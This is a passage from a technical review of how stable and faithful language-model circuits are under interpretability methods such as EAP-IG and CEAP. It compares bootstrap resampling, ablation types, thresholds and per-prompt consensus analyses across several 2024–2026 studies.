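Méloux and colleagues measured the combined effect on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is the same Llama model further trained to follow instructions. For each task and model, they ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets. They also ran it on new datasets from the same broader family of prompts, and on paraphrased prompts.

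The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 with bootstrap datasets, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases. The table shows the bootstrap and new-dataset values for each of the eight task-model combinations in these averages, along with the circuit error.

| Task | Model | Index, bootstrap | Index, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
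| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

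The average for paraphrases covers only five of these combinations, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the very simple agreement prompts. On those five, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap datasets, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap between bootstrap datasets and the other two is wider than in the published averages.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts disturbs a circuit more than replacing them with new ones. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning. But sampling noise affects new datasets too. A bootstrap dataset holds only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, which makes its averages noisier, but two bootstrap datasets share many prompts, which makes their averages more alike. For a simple average, the two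 effects cancel almost exactly, so the average should vary about as much across bootstrap datasets as across new datasets of the same size from the same source.

The conditions therefore probably differ in something else, such as the number or variety of prompts. The circuit errors also suggest this. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap datasets disagree with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets, and a redraw alone would not produce a difference that large. The bootstrap figures are still a fair measure of how unstable the circuits from the original datasets are, but the comparison with 0.790 does not show that resampling is a harsher test than changing the dataset.

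Circuit size also affects how to interpret these numbers. With EAP-IG and the same kind of ablation, Méloux and colleagues list circuits of 7 edges for IOI in both Llama models, 16 and 21 edges for Greater-Than, and 25 and 26 for agreement. Their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 20 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues' target of 1 to 2% of edges would give 325 to 650. Swapping a single edge in a 7-edge circuit lowers the index from 1 to 0.75. A 7-edge circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts also describes the model poorly. The low overlap for IOI in the Llama models therefore shows that the search did not consistently select the same few edges, but leaves open how stable a larger and more faithful circuit would have been.

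The perfect score for agreement in GPT-2 small is no more informative, since the circuit listed there has one edge. Its reported KL divergence from the model is exactly zero, which would mean their output distributions are identical, yet its top prediction differs from the model's on up to 8% of prompts. The evaluation may therefore be faulty. Without this case, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50, and no combination reaches the suggested stability threshold of 0.8.

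In some of the GPT-2 small results, the index clusters around more than one value. Méloux and colleagues say this could come from several distinct circuits or just from a few borderline edges. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data singles out one explanation. Non-identifiability would make circuits unstable, but noise from a small sample or a crude approximation does too, and better methods could reduce that noise.

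They also note that the study covers only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly clear-cut rules, and that open-ended generation might behave differently. The exact scores come from GPT-2 small alone. They argue that other discovery methods face the same difficulty, because any method that looks for a small circuit must combine evidence from a finite set of inputs and then decide which edges to keep. That seems right about the source of the problem, but the amount of instability depends on the method.

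### Scoring edges by conductance

If part of the instability comes from noisy estimates, a better estimate should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a change to EAP-IG that they call conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* equal steps and record the gradient along the way. An edge's activation is a list of numbers. Let $a^k$ be one of these numbers at step *k*, and let $g^k$ be the gradient of the task metric with respect to it. EAP-IG gives it the score

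$$I_{\text{IG}}=\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k,$$

which is the total change in the activation multiplied by the average gradient. CEAP uses

$$I_{\text{cond}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big),$$

which multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step. In both methods, the edge's score is the sum over all the numbers in its activation. The two formulas agree if the activation changes at a constant rate. In a network it usually doesn't, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

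Wu and colleagues constructed an example that shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two branches add their results to form an output, and the input moves through three equal stretches. The first branch's activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3. The branch passes all of this change to the output in the first and last stretches and none in the middle, so it changes the output by 2/3. The second branch's activation rises by 3 in total, and the branch always passes on a third of the change, so it changes the output by 1 and is the more important of the two. EAP-IG multiplies the first branch's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 to get a score of 10/9. It gives the second branch a score of 1, so it ranks the branches in the wrong order because it counts change in the first branch that never reached the output. CEAP gives scores of 2/3 and 1, which are the true effects.

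Wu and colleagues call the missing property additive order preservation. It applies to a function that is a sum of branches. If $\Delta f_b$ is the change in the output that branch *b* contributes as the input moves, a score *I* has the property when

$$|\Delta f_{b_1}|>|\Delta f_{b_2}|\iff|I(b_1)|>|I(b_2)|$$

for every pair of branches. They prove that conductance has it and that EAP-IG's score does not. The proof is short, because adding up gradient times movement along the whole path gives exactly $\Delta f_b$. This holds in the limit of very small steps, and in practice Wu and colleagues took 200.

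The theorem does not fully cover transformers. The residual stream is a sum of branches, but later components mix those branches nonlinearly, and Wu and colleagues present the property as a minimum requirement. The theorem also does not directly establish stability, because a score can rank edges wrongly and still rank them the same way on every dataset. The argument that CEAP should be more stable depends on treating EAP-IG as a noisy approximation to CEAP, and that needed to be tested.

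Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four datasets of 1,000, sampling without replacement within each dataset, so two datasets shared about 100 prompts on average. This gave four circuits at each circuit size, or six pairs to compare. They ran each template separately so that only the words filling the gaps varied. They also used 200 steps for both methods, so finer steps can't explain any difference between them.

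Wu and colleagues report that CEAP's overlap was "higher than, or at least on par with" that of EAP-IG. This is a weaker claim than the abstract's, which says that CEAP can substantially lessen the variance. They plot the comparison as curves over circuit size and give no average gain. To check that the extra stability did not come from picking the same irrelevant edges every time, they also compared faithfulness, and found CEAP's circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's but not consistently more so. They explain that both methods score edges along a path on which the whole network is intact, whereas a faithfulness test corrupts most of the network at once and so takes the activations off that path.

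CEAP can only remove error that the gradient approximation introduces. Even exact scores vary by half their mean between prompts, so a perfect approximation would not remove that variation, and some edges would still score close to the cut-off.

### Circuits that change less

Some searches return nearly the same circuit every time. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The victim was examined by the" is likely to continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with an inanimate cause. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, running the search on three discovery sets with different random seeds. Within each model, the three circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0 and reached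 the same faithfulness at the same size.

Several features of this experiment favour stability. All the prompts follow one template and draw on a limited stock of nouns and verbs, so different samples share many words. Punzo and colleagues searched only on 500 pairs per model for which the model made the right distinction by a clear margin, which excluded prompts on which it behaved differently. Their metric compares the mean score of more than 400 animate nouns with that of more than 400 inanimate ones, which reduces the effect of any particular word. The circuits are also large. Qwen's needed 1.74% of the edges to reach a faithfulness of 85%, and the others needed 7 to 13%. Chance overlap at these sizes is at most 0.07, so size alone cannot explain the result, but one borderline edge matters far less in a circuit of thousands of edges than in one of seven.

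This stability held for new samples of the same kind of prompt. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the prompts and the nouns to be predicted, the circuits often failed, even though the full models still did well.

The edges can also change while something computed from them stays much the same. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to steer a model, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to make some behaviour less likely. Its circuits consist of features rather than attention heads and MLP blocks. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands, each with its own direction in the residual stream. The method connects two features in successive chosen layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar.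 It then keeps the 30 edges most typical of prompts showing the target behaviour, compared with a contrasting set. These edges record which features occur together, but unlike the edges from patching, they have not been tested by removing them.

For each layer *l*, the steering vector is the average direction of the features in the circuit,

$$v_l=\frac{1}{|F_l|}\sum_{i\in F_l}d_{l,i},$$

where $F_l$ is the set of these features and $d_{l,i}$ is the direction of feature *i*. Saadatinia and colleagues drew the target and contrasting prompts twice for Gemma-2-2B and compared the results. For toxic text, the two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.77 and the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, the edge overlap was only 0.58 but the cosine similarity was 0.97. The amount by which steering reduced each behaviour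 was also nearly the same for both draws.

Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, since replacing a few features in a set changes its mean only a little. Averaging may not fully explain it. If the features had unrelated directions, the vectors of two equal-sized sets would have a cosine similarity equal to the fraction of features the sets share. The overlap between features (0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for sycophancy) implies shared fractions of about 0.93 and 0.77. The toxicity vectors are about as similar as shared features alone would make them, but the sycophancy vectors are much more similar, which suggests that the features that dropped out were replaced by others pointing in nearly the same direction. In that case the edge overlap overstates how much the circuit changed.

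But two draws give only one comparison, and other comparisons in the same paper are less favourable. The redrawn circuits had an average edge overlap with the original circuits of 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.77. Steering still worked about as well. However, when Saadatinia and colleagues kept the sycophancy prompts and replaced only the contrasting set with another from the same domain, edge overlap fell to 0.20 and cosine similarity to 0.45, and the reduction in sycophancy shrank from 0.070 to 0.014.

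## Changing the settings of the discovery method

Before a search begins, an analyst chooses the contrasting prompts, what to put in place of an ablated activation, how to estimate each edge's importance, how to combine the estimates from different prompts, and the cutoff for keeping an edge. The model and the task don't determine these choices, and published studies make them differently.

### The corrupted prompt

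A search can only find components that behave differently on the clean and corrupted prompts, so a badly matched corruption can make it miss the components behind a behaviour completely. Saadatinia and colleagues kept their multiple-choice sycophancy prompts but replaced the contrasting set with ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web. Steering with the resulting circuit had no effect on sycophancy. This comparison cannot separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

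The strength of the corruption also matters. Instead of writing corrupted prompts, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the vectors that represent tokens in GPT-2 small, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index between circuits peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on how strongly the analyst disturbs the input. The peak shows that the consistency of the search depends on the amplitude, but it is less direct evidence that weak and strong noise pick out different edges. Testing that would require comparing circuits across amplitudes.

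The choice of corruption made less difference in a protein model. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied ESM-3, which fills in missing amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. When a segment occurs twice in a sequence, the model can copy a missing amino acid from the other occurrence. The researchers corrupted the other occurrence in four ways: replacing every amino acid with a biochemically similar one, replacing half with dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, or masking it. Similar replacements gave the smallest circuits, and most of the components in those circuits also appeared in the circuits from the other corruptions. Circuits were also about as faithful when tested with a different corruption from the one used to find them.

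Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects the size of the circuit more than it does the underlying mechanism. However, all four of their corruptions remove the same information, whereas replacing multiple-choice questions with Wikipedia text changes much more than the behaviour of interest. Their circuits also consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and a circuit can keep the same components while the edges between them change.

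### What replaces an ablated activation

Suppose an edge carries the activation $c+v(x)$, where $c$ is the same for every prompt in the dataset, and $v(x)$ depends on the prompt and averages zero. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation leaves $c$ and removes $v(x)$. Resample ablation also leaves $c$, but it replaces $v(x)$ with $v(x')$ from the corrupted prompt, which may push the model towards a wrong answer. An edge can therefore appear important under one method but not under another.

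*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrated this in a model whose algorithm is known. A tool called Tracr converted a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An edge from the input to an attention head supplies only the token positions, which are the same for every prompt, so $v(x)$ is zero. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which removes the edge's contribution, but not under resample ablation, which leaves the contribution intact.

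Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on this model, searching with resample ablation but using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. None of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both the search and the correct answer, and changed two of the methods to score edges instead of whole components, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless the analyst also specifies the ablation. On IOI, for example, they recommend zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for finding the one that determines which name.

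Miller and colleagues also retested the hand-found IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the other heads. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the median percentage well above 100%, so the circuit gave the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model did. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared used the same procedure.

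Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they averaged the ratios.

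Some scores reached tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues took the wide spread to mean that the circuit often fails to match the model on a given prompt, even though it matches on average. Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the extreme values mostly to division by a number close to zero. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of a faithfulness score from 1, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It was highest on prompts where the full model barely distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, although the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Division by near-zero numbers explains the outliers, but not why the choice of ablation also shifts the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

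Resample ablation can introduce a wrong answer, as it does when testing a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports a player is known for. Mean-ablating everything leaves an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. With resample ablation, the circuit scores 0% because the corrupted prompt always names a player of a different sport. This score does not refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact.

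Later studies have found the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* uses resample ablation to find circuits. When evaluated with mean ablation on the Python documentation task, a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B and a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B scored zero. The circuits that still scored well under a different ablation generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that the choice of ablation matters more when more edges are ablated.

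The choice of ablation can also determine whether an effect appears at all. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models with resample ablation, but it was not significant in any model with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence about the three larger models, because their accuracy fell below 1%, leaving almost no room for an advantage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value that a model may never produce in normal use.

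### The estimator and the averaging rule

Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared seven combinations of settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used EAP, the usual EAP-IG, a version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs, and a "clean-corrupted" method that averages the gradient at only two points. They combined each edge's scores across prompts by taking either the sum, which ranks edges in the same order as the mean, or the median. They replaced an ablated edge's value with its corrupted value, an overall mean or a separate mean for each token position.

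They compared each result with the median circuit of the seven. The table gives each circuit's edge count, the number of edges it shares with the median circuit, and the Jaccard index. The shared counts follow from the reported sizes and indices.

| Estimator, combination, ablation | Greater-Than edges | Shared | Index | IOI edges | Shared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 3 | 2 | 0.286 |
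| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 12 | 2 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG, median, corrupted | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG, sum, positional mean | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, sum, corrupted | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupted | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 9 | 1 | 0.071 |

Several of these circuits are so small that one edge changes the index considerably. The lowest IOI value, 0.071, comes from one shared edge out of 14, and a second shared edge would raise it to 0.154. On Greater-Than, a 10-edge circuit could score at most 0.36 against the 28-edge median circuit, even if the median circuit contained all 10 edges.

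Size does not explain everything, though. On Greater-Than, switching EAP-IG from corrupted values to means added 12 edges and removed none. Switching from the sum to the median replaced most of the circuit, since the 16-edge sum circuit and the 10-edge median circuit share at most three edges.

The mean favours edges that matter a lot on some prompts, while the median favours edges that matter a little on all of them. For example, an edge that scores 1 on 40 of 100 prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. An edge that scores 0.3 on every prompt has a lower mean but a higher median.

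Averaging scores across examples can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a search on examples from two tasks returned a single circuit that combined both mechanisms and was about as faithful as the circuits found separately, so a good faithfulness score does not reveal the mixture. The paper proposes grouping the examples before averaging their scores.

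Most of the Llama circuits in the table also describe the model poorly. They disagree with its top prediction on 69 to 82% of prompts for IOI and 19 to 41% for Greater-Than. Low overlap between two circuits that both fail on most prompts is weak evidence that the model has two working explanations. The same six-edge IOI circuit appears twice in the table. It disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts with corrupted values and 82% with positional means, presumably because of the difference in what replaced the activations outside the circuit.

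The settings mattered less for IOI in GPT-2 small, where circuit error was between 0.10 and 0.14. Three versions of EAP-IG, including the one that uses the median, returned the same 20 edges. The choice of estimator still had a large effect, since EAP-IG on activations returned five edges, and only one of them was among those 20.

### The threshold

Changing another part of the pipeline can also change how many edges are selected. On the IOI task in the base Llama-3.2-1B model, EAP-IG returned seven edges. The clean-corrupted method returned 448, including all seven, so the Jaccard index was 0.016. The 441 extra edges reduced circuit error only from 0.65 to 0.59.

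Lowering the threshold lets more edges into a circuit but does not always make it more faithful, because some edges make the right answer less likely. Suppose three edges add 3, −2.5 and 0.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 1. If their effects simply add up, keeping only the first gives a faithfulness of 3, keeping the first two gives 0.5, and keeping all three gives 1. An analyst could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the circuit depending on whether they stopped after one edge or two.

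Real circuits behave similarly. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical reading. One circuit in Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, while one in a Gemma model had only 0.07. As the threshold fell, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and with reversals. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. Chen and colleagues found that even at a fixed threshold, ACDC can return different circuits depending on the order in which it visits heads.

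### All the choices together

Two analysts may differ in all of these choices at once. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale combined the choices in a grid for IOI in GPT-2 small. The grid had seven discovery objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt for the five ablations that use them, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds, which only selected the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

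Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications, or complete sets of choices. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold. Circuit instability, defined as one minus the Jaccard index, averaged 0.86 over all pairs of specifications. The median Jaccard index was 0.04.

Mahale asked whether circuits could support legal documentation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for this documentation only if a second competent analyst, using the same system and tool, would file a compatible account.

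A fixed program therefore converted every circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. In the main version, it recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the *N* specifications lead to statement *c*, it is

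$$F=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}.$$

The value for Mahale's circuits was 0.73. The most common statement, with 41.1% of specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Mahale calls a statement filable at a tolerance α if the most common statement accounts for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the specifications. Even a tolerance of 20% requires a share of 80%, about twice the observed share. The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale's simplest statement for them had only two possible forms, but it still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

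The table shows the flip rate when all analysts agree on one choice and remain free to vary the others.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 |
| Ablation | 0.701 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 |
| Threshold | 0.707 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.709 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 |
| Seed | 0.731 |

Agreeing on any single choice leaves the flip rate well above zero. Agreeing on both the ablation and the corrupted prompts might lower it more than these figures suggest, because that combination accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size strongly affects the statement. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits.

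This comparison depends heavily on two circuit sizes. About 53% of the equal-size pairs consist of 10-edge circuits, with a flip rate of 0.45, and 36% consist of 10,000-edge circuits, which all yield the same statement. Without the 5,000-edge and 10,000-edge circuits, the flip rate rises to about 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.70 for random ones. The discovered circuits flip less often than random ones at every size up to 200 edges, but more often from 500 to 2,000 edges, where nearly all random circuits yield the same statement.

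Different statements could still describe circuits that behave alike, so Mahale also measured functional instability, the share of prompts on which only one of the two circuits is right. It was 0.3972, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.0146. Mahale therefore rejects the view that the search merely samples interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

But many of these circuits barely perform the task. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits had an accuracy of about 51%, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. The selection rule accepted 99.7% of specifications that used comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Kappa remained below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which reached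 95% accuracy, so weak circuits alone do not explain the low agreement. Still, including them makes the overall figures a poor guide to how much analysts would disagree if they reported only circuits that work.

The study covers one task in one small model, and only the settings available in one software library. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared. Larger models have more layers and components where circuits could differ, and Mahale leaves open whether the flip rate would rise or fall.

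## How far the circuits of individual inputs agree

When a discovery method averages scores over a dataset, a component that matters greatly on a few prompts can get the same average as one that matters a little on all of them. If a component helps the right answer on some prompts and hurts it on others, its scores can cancel out. The table gives invented scores for four components on four prompts.

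| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Keeping the two components with the largest absolute averages gives the circuit {A, B}. This circuit includes B, which has no effect on three of the four prompts, and omits C, which has a large effect on all four. Searching each prompt separately would give {B, C} for the first and {A, C} for the other three, so the averaged circuit matches none of the per-prompt circuits.

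### Six tasks, one prompt at a time

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how often the same parts of a model recur in the circuits for different prompts. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easier and harder parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

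For each task and model, they ran a separate search on each of 1,000 prompts. Their circuits are sets of nodes rather than edges. In one version the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, of which the models have between 234 and 1,188. In the other they are the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, of which there are 229,376 to 350,208. The circuit $C_i$ for prompt *i* contains the highest-scoring *K*% of nodes, with *K* set to 10 in the main results. The consensus set $S_P$ contains every node that appears in at least a share *P* of the *n* per-prompt circuits, and reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that lies in the consensus set:

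$$\text{Reuse@}P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

In the invented example, the consensus set at *P* = 50% is {A, C}. It covers half of the first prompt's circuit and all of the other three circuits, so reuse is 0.875. At *P* = 100% only C remains, and reuse falls to 0.5.

Li and Subramani then zeroed the activations of the nodes in the consensus set and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Because removing any part of a model can be expected to reduce accuracy, they also zeroed an equal number of random nodes from outside the set. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the consensus set instead of the random nodes, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy a task loses from zeroing its own consensus set and the accuracy it loses from zeroing another task's set. The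 table gives the results for *P* = 50% from EAP-IG and from relevance patching (RelP), which uses different rules for passing gradients back through the nonlinear parts of the network.

| Nodes and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
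| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task, and the opposite is true of circuits made of neurons. Mean ablation gave the same pattern. Component reuse also depends on the consensus threshold, *P*. With EAP-IG, mean reuse was 60.8% at *P* = 85% and 38.5% when a component had to appear in all 1,000 circuits.

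High component reuse is almost guaranteed in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit contains 24 components. EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks so highly that they make up about 20 to 24 of these components on average, depending on the task. Even if the MLP blocks in each circuit were chosen at random, every block would appear in more than half of the circuits, and reuse would be between 83% and 99%. The measured reuse was 91% to 100%. Much of this consistency therefore comes from EAP-IG ranking MLP blocks highly, and is weak evidence about how the model adds numbers or answers science questions. In the Llama and Qwen models, most circuit components are attention heads, so agreement between prompts is more informative.

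The necessity of EAP-IG's component circuits is also hard to interpret. Li and Subramani intended the random nodes to match the consensus set in both type and number. But judging by the sizes and compositions they list, each consensus set contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few outside the set to match it. The 0.56 may therefore partly measure how much performance drops when a model loses most of its MLP blocks. The neuron circuits don't have this problem because plenty of neurons remain outside the consensus set.

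The specificity gap doesn't rely on random nodes. It is near zero for EAP-IG's component circuits because the consensus sets overlap so much across tasks. The sets of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and in one Gemma model the sets for Boolean expressions and IOI were identical. The sets that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

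In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six of EAP-IG's consensus sets: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended mainly to the body of the prompt, and often to the tokens that mattered most: the digits in addition, "true" and "false" in Boolean expressions, and the names in IOI. A head like this could be useful for many tasks without being part of an algorithm they share.

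Addition was the main task with task-specific components. Li and Subramani ablated the components that appeared in every addition circuit but were missing from another task's strict consensus set. This removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the equivalent components hurt unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

At the neuron level, a few recurring neurons matter a great deal. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus sets averaged 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. It is less clear why the remaining neurons are reused so little. The model may use different neurons for different sums. Alternatively, scoring errors could change which neurons are selected, since many of the hundreds of thousands of neurons probably score close to the 10% cut-off and scores from a single prompt are not averaged to reduce error. The experiment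 does not distinguish between these explanations.

On IOI, a consensus set can miss the part of the computation that changes from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Zeroing the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. When they zeroed the top 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability shrank by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, but the second ablation removed over 1,000 features per prompt, so some of the difference may come from the number removed.

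All of these models have at most about 4 billion parameters, and the tasks require short answers. The same trade-off might not appear in larger models or longer tasks.

### Stability as a property of the model

Sun treats differences between the circuits of individual inputs as evidence about the model. If a model has learned a general procedure, it should apply that procedure to every kind of input, so instability should predict where the model fails to generalise. Sun tested this by measuring the rank correlation between soft circuits, which give every edge an importance score instead of keeping or discarding it. The three case studies differ in how well they distinguish instability in the model from noise in the measurement.

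The first concerns addition in Gemma-2-2b. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand (one to eight) and extracted one soft circuit for each subtask. Two subtasks belonged to the same family if their circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, or if a chain of such pairs linked them. This gave roughly five families: problems with operands of equal length, with operands whose lengths differ by one digit, with a longer first operand, with a longer second operand, and with a single-digit second operand. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, and 80% of the families appeared as the threshold rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

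The order of the operands doesn't change a sum, so a model that had learned this should treat a seven-digit number plus a two-digit number the same way as a two-digit number plus a seven-digit number. In Gemma-2-2b, these problems fell into different families, and accuracy was generally higher with the longer number first. For some pairs of lengths, swapping the order changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but changed sharply between some neighbouring subtasks from different families. Sun fitted exponential curves to two of the families, and they explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy. But each curve had three adjustable parameters and was apparently fitted to only eight subtasks, so a close fit is not surprising.

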